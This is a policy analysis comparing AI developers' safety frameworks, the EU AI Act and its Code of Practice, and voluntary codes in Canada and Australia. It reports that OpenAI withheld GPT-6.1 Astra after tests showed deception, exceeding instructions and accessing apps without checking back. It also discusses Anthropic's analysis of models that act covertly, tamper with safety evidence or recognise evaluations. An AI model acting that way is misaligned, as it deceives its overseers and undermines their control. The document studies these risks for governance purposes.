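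Two of the four thresholds in version 3.4 can no longer be assessed by looking at the model alone. One concerns misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, meaning AI that might act against its developers' intentions. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have some capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. The same model could be below this threshold as a chatbot but above it as an agent that writes Anthropic's training code.

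Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons plausibly connected with automation. In Anthropic's example of doubling, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, so effective scale grows 9-fold. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, making the growth 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Testing one model before release could not establish that the pace had doubled, because that depends on the progress of research over time.

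The policy also replaced fixed safety levels with Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months instead of with each model. A report covers all the company's publicly deployed models and any internal model whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those in earlier reports. At a minimum, that includes internal models doing large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic determines between reports that a new internal model meets this standard, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

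A company that writes its own thresholds can change them. Anthropic issued five versions of its safety policy between February and July 2026, and in version 3.3 it revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". Such revisions may well be sensible when nobody knows exactly how to measure these dangers. In February, the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier threshold for automated research, but admitted that ruling this out required more subjective assessments than it would like.

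Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) focuses more on individual models. It tracks three areas of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Events in the summer of 2026 showed how much the framework left for OpenAI to decide internally. The company had a security incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity.

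OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company responded by pausing reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. It also isolated research workloads from the internet and extended its monitoring, which had not covered every training run or other use of models with tools. Staff who receive the most serious alerts must now pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the compute needed for the monitored work.

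None of these measures depends on a release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets safeguards for each stage: contained environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and protection against misuse once customers have access. OpenAI had said in August it would revise the Preparedness Framework to bring training and deployment together. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as its public summary under the European code of practice.

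Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the version METR examined, uses "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model or system may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added protections. Google derives these levels by identifying the main ways a model could cause such harm and then the minimum abilities it would need. The framework covers harmful manipulation and misalignment as well as weapons, cyberattacks and automated research.

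Whether a model reaches a capability threshold can depend partly on assumptions about the world it will enter. A model reaches Google's first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gives attackers with low to medium resources enough help, in specified scenarios, to add expected harm on a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI. To apply this threshold, Google has to test the model and also judge who the attackers are and what they could do unaided.

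### Domain of use and type of release

NVIDIA's and Cohere's frameworks give more weight to how a model is used. METR notes that both emphasise domain-specific risks instead of concentrating only on catastrophes. NVIDIA's risk categories depend on what the model can do, what it is for and how autonomously it acts. They include cyberattacks, weapons and unlawful discrimination at scale. Cohere's list covers malware, child sexual exploitation, and outputs that lead to illegal discrimination or insecure code.

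A framework that focuses on how models are used, as NVIDIA's and Cohere's do, can address ordinary harms that fall below a threshold for catastrophe. For example, a model may rank job applicants unfairly without being close to helping anyone build a weapon. But it is harder to tell from such a framework when the company has to stop. METR found no capability thresholds in either company's framework. NVIDIA's includes conditions for halting development but not deployment, and Cohere's has no conditions for halting either. Both companies could still set a stopping point for a particular domain, such as an unacceptable rate of discriminatory decisions.

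The Partnership on AI's *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* takes a different route. The Partnership on AI brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, and its guidance is for "foundation model" providers, roughly the developers of general-purpose models. A provider picks one of three model types:

- specialised models with a narrow purpose, such as music generators,
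- advanced narrow models and general-purpose ones,
- frontier models that significantly advance on the state of the art.

The provider then picks a release type. It might publish the weights, offer access through a controlled service, keep the model inside the company, or release it for research. Each of the 12 possible pairings has its own list of practices.

The release type determines what the developer can still do after release. A provider that hosts a model can monitor how customers use it, restrict their access or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it cannot shut down the systems that other people build with them. For a specialised model with open weights, the guidance recommends safety features that users cannot easily remove, and only light monitoring through public feedback. Williams and colleagues found that fine-tuning can cheaply remove safety training, which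 makes such safety features hard to achieve.

The guidance's model types also depend partly on the product. One sign of a frontier model is that its provider lets it execute commands or act in the real world through a released interface. Connecting an existing model to live databases can count as a significant update and call for a new review, even if the trained network stays the same. This handles the boundary between model and system better than a rule based on training computation.

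The guidance is still written for the provider. It calls for documentation that helps downstream developers use the model safely, and acknowledges that those developers need to assess risks in their own domains. Even if OpenAI followed it perfectly and Epic had good instructions, Epic or the hospital would still have to design the check on a patient's summary.

### OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra

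On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) describes the decision as a delay, while other outlets reported a cancellation. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

In tests, the model was more persistent in completing tasks but also more likely to exceed its instructions. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Jain described high levels of deception and a failure to check back for further directions. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at working without human assistance. The model's greater independence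 was thus largely the source of both its commercial appeal and its danger.

This is good evidence for acting on the model. One company found the fault before release and, with a single decision, kept it out of every product that would have used GPT-6.1 Astra. Downstream developers would have had more trouble finding it, because each would have seen only its own tasks, and deception is difficult to recognise without an earlier model or a wider set of tests for comparison.

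But the model failed because of its behaviour, whereas the three tracked categories in OpenAI's 2025 framework concern capability. A very capable model can ask permission at every step while a less capable one ignores its limits. OpenAI had announced in August that it would require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, so the September decision fits its newer practice better than its older thresholds. Testing this behaviour also means testing a system of some kind, because a model cannot exceed its authority over an application unless testers give it applications and some limits.

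Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra was also a blunt measure, because OpenAI restricted the model itself and so blocked low-risk uses along with high-risk ones. A tool like Epic's, with one fixed instruction and no power to act, would have given the model little opportunity to overstep, although a deceptive summary could still do harm. An agent with access to a company's email would have given it much more. Restricting the model still seems right when the developer cannot control how thousands of customers will connect it.

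Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, accepts the decision but argues that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The case partly supports his view, since OpenAI chose the tests and the standard, and its leaders could have decided the other way. The decision also did not remove the model from OpenAI's own computers. Jain said that development had to be safe inside the company as well as after release, but a decision about release cannot ensure safety inside the company.

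### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) mainly covers internal use. For most kinds of misalignment it considers, Anthropic judges catastrophic harm less likely to come from customers' use than from use inside the company. A misaligned model could do unusual damage inside the company because it might influence how Anthropic trains its successors or tamper with the evidence about their safety. The report describes how staff review models before internal deployment and monitor them afterwards.

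In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but the reviewers state that it made no redactions and that none of their conclusions changed.

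Anthropic first claims that its models are unlikely to be very capable of acting covertly. It then argues that the misalignment it knows about has a low expected harm, that it would very likely have noticed severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour, and that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from most of the remaining misalignment. It acknowledges, among other limitations, that models may have stronger covert abilities than it believes and that abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

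Limited ability is only a temporary reassurance that the risk is low, because the next model may not have the same limits. Safeguards would then have to contain the risk. Testing the model can measure its abilities, but it cannot show whether Anthropic's monitoring works, because that depends on the company's staff, software and internal permissions. Outsiders need access to check the monitoring, and the October reviewers had less access than Anthropic has since announced for independent evaluators.

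A second review followed in November, this time with extensive non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Two informed parties could thus agree about the danger and still disagree about whether a threshold had been passed, which is awkward for a framework that relies on the threshold to trigger the duty.

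It also matters who makes that judgement. Under Anthropic's policy, a full outside review becomes mandatory when the company concludes that a model has crossed its automated-research threshold and the public report omits information important to judging the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review at other times. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and may publish anything except confidential information. These protections are useful, but a mandatory review still depends on Anthropic's own judgement that the threshold has been crossed.

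### What a test before release can and cannot find

The best argument for placing duties on the model is that few companies have to meet them. Twenty companies joined the Seoul commitments, while many thousands of organisations build on such companies' models. A developer can also act before any customer is exposed, and its fixes reach many products at once. These advantages matter most for dangers such as a model helping someone make biological weapons, which the makers of ordinary products have little reason to test for.

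Safety frameworks need to apply before a model's public release. OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident concerned research and training, and Anthropic judges the misalignment risk to be greater inside the developer than outside it. A framework that attached every duty to public release would not cover the period when a new model may have broad access and few outsiders know it exists.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes Astra's Critical ability as finding and exploiting unknown security flaws across many well-protected systems, "with the right tools and access". OpenAI can supply likely tools in a test, but customers may connect others after release. Developers and customers can also make a system more capable without improving the base model. Test results may also mislead, because a model that behaves well when it recognises a test offers little assurance about how it will behave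 in a hospital. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its report that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

More tests of the same kind would not close these gaps without reports from the organisations that use the model. Anthropic says its policy focuses on catastrophic risks and leaves other harms to its usage policy and separate research. A discharge summary with the wrong dose would not cross any of the policy's thresholds, so the hospital still has to check summaries against patients' notes.

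## The EU dispute over foundation models and the Code of Practice

The frontier companies wrote their own frameworks, whereas in the European Union, governments, companies and campaigners spent much of 2023 arguing over whether the law should apply to models at all. The resulting law sets requirements for both models and applications, and a voluntary code helps model developers comply.

### A draft law built on intended purpose

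The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal took the same approach as EU law on products such as toys and toasters. The manufacturer states a product's *intended purpose*, and the requirements depend on the risks of that purpose. Software for sorting job applications would face strict requirements because its maker intended it for hiring.

A general-purpose model has no single purpose to state. *A law for foundation models*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, compares such models to digital plasticine and argues that the draft AI Act could not cover them even in principle. The draft also sorted systems into risk classes by use, which works only if a system is kept to that use. Most people in the dispute said "foundation model" for what the final Act calls a "general-purpose AI model".

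Because of this gap, a downstream company that turned a model into a recruitment tool would have given it an intended purpose and so become fully accountable for it, even for training data and design choices the company had never seen. The company could have faced a penalty of up to 4% of worldwide turnover, according to the essay, while the model's developer would have escaped responsibility.

Both EU lawmaking bodies tried to close the gap. The Council, which represents national governments, proposed requirements for general-purpose AI on risk management, data, documentation, accuracy and cybersecurity. The European Parliament's 2023 text set nine duties for developers of foundation models, including testing the models and reducing foreseeable risks with help from independent experts. In the essay's example of a city that buys a recruitment tool built on GPT-4, OpenAI would be responsible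 for the model, the tool's maker for the tool, and the city for how it used the tool on applicants.

The essay supported this division but objected that the Parliament's duties would apply equally to every developer, large or small. It proposed limiting those duties to a short list of "systemic" models, chosen by measures such as training computation, capability and number of users.

### Google and three governments ask for codes

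By autumn 2023 the negotiators were considering tiers, with extra duties for very capable models. Google opposed much of this in an October paper, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*. It wanted the law to cover general-purpose AI only in high-risk applications. It also proposed that the Commission work with industry and AI experts to write a separate code of practice for the most advanced models.

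Much of the paper argues against numerical thresholds. Two developers could train models with the same amount of computation, but only one might check its data and keep testing for safety. User numbers are also a poor guide, because a model with few users can do great damage if those users make decisions in critical sectors. Google preferred tests of what a model can do, which it compared to crash tests for cars.

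This preference weakens the case for exempting models. Google's paper attributes risk to the "presence of harmful capabilities", and finding them requires examining the model. Google objected mainly to crude thresholds and prescriptive testing rules, such as compulsory testing by outsiders.

In November 2023, the governments of Italy, France and Germany circulated *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*, a joint "non-paper", or informal document for negotiators. It argued that the inherent risks lie in how people apply AI systems and that the Act should regulate applications. For foundation models, it proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct".

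The mandatory part was a *model card*, a document in which a developer describes how a model works, its capabilities and its limits. A card might give the number of parameters, the intended use, and the results of bias studies and security tests. A governance body could check the cards. There would be no sanctions at first, but they could follow an observation period and an impact assessment if developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules and failed to correct the breaches.

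### The argument for regulating uses alone

Several writers have made complementary arguments for regulating only uses. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted in Willison (2024), argues that the creator of a model cannot rule out harmful use, any more than the developer of a web browser or word processor can. If the law made creators liable anyway, only big companies with well-funded legal teams could afford to build such tools. The law can already punish the person who does the harm. The investment firm a16z points out that someone who attacks another person with a hammer is liable without any special rules on making hammers.

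Duties on the model also leave much of the risk unaddressed, partly because, as Wang and colleagues object, model-level rules are broad but shallow. Another reason, given in Engler's (2022) *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move*, is that good model design cannot settle whether anyone should build a particular application at all. For example, a rule against emotion recognition in the workplace has to name that use.

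The argument has become stronger as models have begun to act through other software. An article in Fortune (2026) contends that a regulator who relied on pre-release tests would have to anticipate every harmful task, tool and setting, including tools that did not yet exist. It recommends continuous evaluation in real use.

Together these points make a good case that application rules are necessary. They are sufficient only if whoever controls the use can also find and remove the danger. To address this, Engler proposed requiring developers to hand over the model itself, with documentation of its data and training, for high-risk uses such as hiring and medicine. The downstream company could then test and alter the model freely, and could fairly bear all the responsibility.

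Engler concedes that his proposal does nothing about what he calls proliferation harms, such as harassment and non-consensual pornography, and probably makes them slightly worse. He thought no measure at the model level could prevent them. That is too pessimistic about models that a developer hosts, because the developer can screen requests and cut off abusive users. A developer that hands over its model loses those powers, so his remedy would help a hospital check its own tool but make it harder for the developer to stop misuse by others.

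### Are models like programming languages?

The best-known comparison came from Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral AI, in a statement that Willison (2023) reproduces. Mensch argued that nobody regulates the programming language C, even though people can write malware in it. Instead, governments ban the malware and network owners strengthen their defences. He described language models as a more abstract way of programming computers than C, and saw nothing in their behaviour that justified different rules.

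The comparison with C works for blame, since someone who uses a model to write malware is responsible for it, just as a C programmer would be. Better network security also helps against both kinds of malware. The comparison works less well for ability, because C lets programmers write attacks they already understand, while a capable model can supply understanding the user lacks. That difference has grown since 2023, as Astra's Critical rating for cybersecurity shows.

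A model also differs from C because it adds behaviour that nobody downstream wrote, such as inventing a diagnosis or, in the case of GPT-6.1 Astra, exceeding its instructions. A C program does what its author wrote, apart from occasional faults in the compiler, the software that turns C into machine instructions. A faulty compiler is therefore a better comparison than the language. Programmers can work around a compiler fault, but they expect the compiler's maker to fix it, because the same fault can affect every program the compiler produces.

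A developer that hosts its own model also has more control over it than the designers of C have over the language, because the developer can monitor how people use the model and withdraw it. Mensch's comparison fits models with published weights best, but their developers have to look for dangerous abilities before publication because they cannot withdraw the model afterwards.

### Flaws that pass to every product

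The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, answered the three governments in *Protect the EU AI Act*. It accepts that downstream developers must reduce the risks of their own uses, but argues that a more accurate model would make all the applications built on it more reliable, and that biased training data would increase discriminatory outputs whatever those developers did. The institute calls the model a single point of failure. It also rejects the hammer comparison, because restrictions on making and distributing a technology can reduce the harm it does even when people misuse it.

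This shows that developers should do some of the work, but not how much. In the earlier example of a drafting tool and a clinical tool, halving the model's error rate helped both products, but a check in the clinic prevented more harm. The institute's argument is strongest for faults that a downstream company cannot see or has no reason to look for.

Speaking to a Canadian parliamentary committee, Jeremie Harris made a similar distinction. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, he argued that some of the more extreme risks come "irreducibly" from the model, because nobody can count the uses of a tool like ChatGPT, let alone regulate them one at a time. He said other risks need rules for applications, which he considered complementary to rules for models.

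Both sides claimed to be protecting small companies. Howard feared that duties on models would mean that only large firms could build them. The Future of Life Institute feared that application-only rules would push the burden onto firms that know less about the model, a concern that the European Digital SME Alliance had raised on behalf of 45,000 enterprises. Application-only rules help a start-up that trains its own models, but may hurt one that builds a recruitment tool on somebody else's model.

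The institute was also sceptical of codes because companies can interpret them selectively or leave them, as X (formerly Twitter) left the EU's code on disinformation. It added that model cards had existed since 2019 and rely on the developer's own assessment. These objections apply well to the non-paper's first phase, in which a developer could have broken the code without penalty.

### Duties on both layers

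The final Act, published in July 2024, regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities.

| | Applications | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The use, such as hiring, credit scoring or exam marking | Generality, with further duties for the most advanced capabilities |
| Who must act | The system's provider and its deployer | The model's provider |
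| Main duties | No prohibited practices; risk management and human oversight for high-risk uses; disclosure for some others | Documentation and a copyright policy for all; testing, risk reduction, security and incident reporting for the most advanced |
| Start of the main duties | Most bans in February 2025; high-risk duties in December 2027 and August 2028 | Duties in August 2025; enforcement in August 2026 |

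The heavier model duties concern *systemic risk*. The Act defines this as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", with a significant effect on the EU market and the potential to spread widely through products built on the model. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act therefore covers a company whose model only matches the most advanced ones, whereas the White House promises of July 2023 exempted it. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, the kind of threshold Google had opposed.

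The EU also kept the codes that Google and the three governments wanted, but backed them with a law. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code, published on 10 July 2025, as a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts. Developers can choose whether to sign, but must meet the legal duties either way. The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while the chapter on safety and security applies only to the few whose models carry systemic risk. When the drafters released the code, they gave OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of such models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

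### The safety chapter, step by step

The safety chapter resembles the companies' own frameworks but adds a regulator. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commits each signatory to writing a framework that describes how it will assess and reduce systemic risks. The signatory then gives the European Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy and reviews the framework at least once a year.

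For each model, the developer then identifies the risks. Four are compulsory:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks,
- loss of human control over the model,
- large-scale cyberattacks,
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

The developer must also consider other risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, and decide which are systemic. For each systemic risk, it writes scenarios, tests the model, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. Qualified outsiders must also test the model, unless it is similar to or safer than one already assessed as safe, or the developer searched early and found nobody suitable.

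The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable. It sets its own *risk tiers*, which must be measurable and, for the four compulsory risks, defined by what the model can do. At least one tier must be above the model's current level. The developer must also include a safety margin, because tests may have missed some abilities and people may get around the safeguards. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer may not proceed until it has reduced the risk and repeated the assessment.

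Safeguards can include cleaning the training data, filtering requests and answers, and opening access in stages. The developer must also protect the weights from theft, unless the model is less capable than one that anybody can already download. One company can therefore end another's security duty under the code by publishing its own weights.

Before putting the model on the market, the developer sends the AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable and what conditions would make them unacceptable. For its most capable models, it normally updates the report every six months. The developer also names people responsible for the risks and reports serious incidents on a fixed schedule. The first incident report is due within 2 days if the model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death,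 and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

As in the company frameworks, the weak point is that developers still write the tiers that determine when they must stop. However, the AI Office sees their full reasoning and can question it. The public may see much less, since signatories publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

### Systems in a code for models

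Samwald and colleagues state that the safety chapter is relevant only to providers of models, "not AI systems". But they use "model" more broadly than Sun and colleagues do. One model can have many versions, including ones with different tools or safeguards, and the duties cover whichever versions matter to the risk. The chapter therefore covers much of what Sun and colleagues would call a system.

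The developer has to assess the software that others may build the model into, as far as it can reasonably foresee this. Its tests must match the expected conditions of use, for example by giving the model the same tools that planned products will have. If the developer knows that customers already connect similar models to certain kinds of software, the tests should reflect that too, unless it can rule out a similar use. This partly answers the Fortune article, although nobody can test a tool that does not yet exist.

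After releasing a model, a developer that uses it in its own products, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, must monitor the model in those products. It must update its report to the AI Office if new tools, new integrations or more computation at run time materially undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. It must also tell downstream companies and users how to report serious incidents.

All of this depends on what the developer can find out. It must keep a detailed description of how systems use its model, but only "insofar as the Signatory is aware". OpenAI could describe ChatGPT thoroughly but know little about the instruction Epic wrote for its summariser. The chapter also concerns systemic risks, so it would not normally cover a transplant assessment missing from one hospital's summaries. The Act leaves such faults to its rules on applications or to other law.

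### Who signed, and what enforcement adds

On 1 August 2025, Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported that 26 companies had signed and Meta had declined. By September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Mistral and Aleph Alpha had also signed, although the Future of Life Institute had presumed that the three governments wanted to protect these two companies from regulation. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list.

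xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Signing makes this easier. For signatories, the European Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they follow the code. A company that stays outside needs its own explanation of how it meets the Act.

The benefit is limited because the code gives no presumption of conformity, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, explains. Under EU product law, a company gains this presumption by following an official *harmonised standard*, and authorities then assume that the company complies unless they can show otherwise. The Commission had not yet asked anyone to write such standards for general-purpose models.

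The model duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) sets out. It can also fine a model provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers answer the main objection to codes, because a company that abandons the code is still bound by its legal duties and loses only the easier way of showing that it meets them.

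Enforcement still depends on clear duties, and the scope of the duty to report incidents is uncertain. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* notes that OpenAI did not report an incident involving RubyGems in May 2026, and suggests that doubt about the duty's scope may be part of the reason. The duty depends on the Act's definition of a serious incident, which refers to the malfunction of an AI *system* that leads to certain harms. This definition does not clearly cover problems a model causes during a developer's own tests, a kind of incident the Commission has since taken an interest in.

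### When a modified model gets a new provider

A downstream developer can take on a provider's duties in either layer. In the application layer, this depends on the system and its purpose. Besides the substantial modifications and changes of purpose already mentioned, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) lists selling another company's high-risk system under one's own name as a way to become a provider. A hospital that began using a general chatbot to rank emergency patients would become a provider because it had changed the system's purpose, even though it had not changed the model.

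At the model layer, the test concerns training. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a downstream developer counts as the provider of a new model if its modification uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. If the developer cannot find out the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the Act's threshold. The new provider's duties cover only the modification. Epic's fixed instruction involves no training, so Epic would not become the provider of GPT-4 under this test.

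If the original training took 3 × 10^25 operations, a modification would have to use more than 10^25 to exceed the threshold. Williams and colleagues report that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training. If computation is roughly proportional to cost, fine-tuning would typically use less than 3 × 10^23 operations, which is about 3% of the threshold. The threshold gives thousands of small firms certainty about their status, but it is a poor way to identify dangerous changes, because cheap fine-tuning can be enough to remove a model's safety training.

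Williams and colleagues compare three ways to deal with modified models:

- **Regulate downstream developers.** A regulator could act directly against a company that had made a model more dangerous. It would also have to supervise a large and varied group, many of whom lack the money to comply or the access to find the problem.
- **Regulate the original developers.** They would have to anticipate modifications, for example by fine-tuning the model themselves to see what happens, screening customers and restricting risky changes. This keeps the number of regulated firms small, but it could encourage developers to forbid useful changes or watch their customers closely. Many of the measures do not work once the weights are public.
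- **Add no new rules.** Governments could clarify negligence law or publish voluntary guidance. This is cheap and quick to change, though many small firms might ignore the guidance, and injured people may struggle to prove which company was at fault.

Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance for both original and downstream developers, and making original developers responsible for foreseeable modifications. The guidance would ask downstream developers to build only on models whose makers provide documentation and accept incident reports. Regulators would watch for harm from modified models before placing duties on those who modify them. This caution fits the evidence, since Williams and colleagues found few verifiable cases of such harm, perhaps because it is hard to prove that a modification was the cause.

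If duties on downstream developers became necessary, they would apply only to developers that modify a model the law already covers. The developer must also have knowingly changed the model's safeguards in a significant way, or have other reason to think the risk might now be unacceptable. The developer would then have to register and show that the modified model was safe enough. Heavy use of computation would be only one warning sign among several. This is a better test of danger than the one-third rule, but it is harder to apply because companies would have to judge the risk of their own changes.

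The code's safety chapter already reflects part of the second option. Signatories must check whether their safeguards withstand fine-tuning attacks, and their tests must match the skill of the people who might misuse the model.

### High-risk applications must wait

The duties for high-risk uses were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. According to the European Parliament, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

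Missing standards were one reason. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to supply them by April 2025 and then by August 2025, but they missed both deadlines. The first standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, regards the changes as largely cosmetic and argues that they only gave the EU more time.

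Some rules on applications already apply. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists eight practices that the EU has banned since February 2025, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. A ninth ban, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, takes effect in December 2026.

Google and the three governments wanted law on applications first and codes for models, but the reverse happened. The Commission can now fine the developer of an advanced model, while an employer that uses AI to rank job applicants has another year before the Act's high-risk duties apply. Until then, applicants have to rely mainly on older discrimination and data protection laws, and on any safeguards the employer and its supplier adopt voluntarily.

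## Canada, Australia and Singapore: duties for those who deploy AI

The EU backs its duties for model developers with fines, while Canada, Australia and Singapore have relied mainly on voluntary documents. These three governments also have less power over the companies that train the most capable models. None of the three countries hosts a developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold that *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses to define the frontier. Cohere, a Canadian company, trains general-purpose models, but they fall below that threshold. Most organisations under these governments' jurisdiction use or adapt models trained by others.

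### Canada divides one code between two roles

Canada's code dates from September 2023 and covers generative AI systems with general-purpose abilities. The federal ministry behind it, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023), divides the work between *developers* and *managers*. Developers include companies that train models and companies that build systems. A manager puts a system into operation for its own staff or for clients, controls access to it and monitors it. In the San Diego case, OpenAI would be a developer and the hospital a manager, while Epic would probably be both.

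The code assigns each of 18 measures to developers, managers or both. Some measures apply only to systems open to the public, which more people can misuse. Five of the measures show how the division works.

| Measure | Developer | Manager |
|---|---|---|
| Assess foreseeable harm, including harm from misuse | Yes | Yes |
| Test the system on many tasks and in many contexts before deployment | Yes | No |
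| Watch for harm during use, then tell the developer or limit the use | No | Yes |
| Keep a database of reported incidents and update the system | Yes | No |
| Assess and reduce cybersecurity risk | Yes | Only for public systems |

For systems in general, developers have 12 measures and managers have five. Three apply to both groups: running a risk management programme, sharing information with other companies, and assessing foreseeable harm. For systems available to the public, developers have 16 measures and managers have six, and cybersecurity becomes a fourth shared measure. Developers of these systems must also arrange outside audits before release and describe their training data.

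The ministry's *Frequently asked questions for the Voluntary Code of Conduct* illustrates how the measures on monitoring and incidents work together, using the example of a system that gives inaccurate health advice. The system's manager should notice the problem and may be able to fix it by adjusting its own safeguards. If not, the manager reports the incident to the developer, who records it and updates the system.

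The duty to test is less well assigned. Only the developer has to test the system in many contexts, although it may never see the ones that matter. Managers must assess the risk of malicious use but do not have to build safeguards against it. The ministry's *Implementation guide for managers of Artificial intelligence systems* partly fills the gap in testing by suggesting that managers try the system on varied real inputs, test again after significant updates, and verify critical outputs where errors could do serious harm.

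The larger weakness is that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Midjourney have not signed, although the ministry gives ChatGPT, Bard, Llama and Midjourney as good examples of what the code should cover. The 46 signatories include Cohere and IBM, which train models, as well as a bank, payment companies, research institutes and Quebec's regulator of real estate brokers. A signatory that builds on GPT-4 has promised to report faults to OpenAI, which has not promised, under this code, to keep a record of them.

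The ministry intended the code as an interim measure until the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act could take effect. That bill died when Parliament was prorogued before the 2025 election, according to MLT Aikins' *The legal landscape of generative AI in Canada*. A Canadian expert whom Schwab and colleagues interviewed did not expect a general AI law to follow, and thought the code had little influence without the major frontier developers.

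### Australia starts with the businesses that use AI

The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) sets out ten "guardrails" on matters such as accountability, testing, human control and record keeping. They apply to both developers and deployers, but the detailed guidance is mostly for deployers. During consultation, the department heard that deployers, who make up most of the Australian businesses using AI, needed guidance most. It also expected the guidance to help deployers work with developers on safety. It left the more complex guidance for developers to the next version.

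In the meantime, the standard relied on deployers to influence developers through contracts. The guardrails come with advice on buying AI. Under the seventh, for example, the buyer and supplier should agree in their contract on a process for handling contested outcomes.

This works best for large buyers. The department's worked example is NewCo, a fictional company with 50 employees and annual turnover of $3.5 million, which wants a chatbot for its website. A company of that size can choose between suppliers but is unlikely to persuade any of them to change their standard terms.

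NewCo can, however, decide not to use AI at all. In another of the department's examples, an organisation considers facial recognition, works through the guardrails and finds that solutions without AI would serve its goals better. Testing the model could not have shown this, because it depends on the organisation's alternatives.

The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources published a successor on 21 October 2025. The National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025) reduces the ten guardrails to six practices:

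- decide who is accountable,
- understand impacts and plan for them,
- measure and manage risks,
- share essential information,
- test and monitor,
- maintain human control.

The new guidance also extends the detailed practices to developers and marks those that are particularly relevant to developers or to deployers. It comes in two versions, a short one for beginners and small organisations and a longer one for technical and governance staff.

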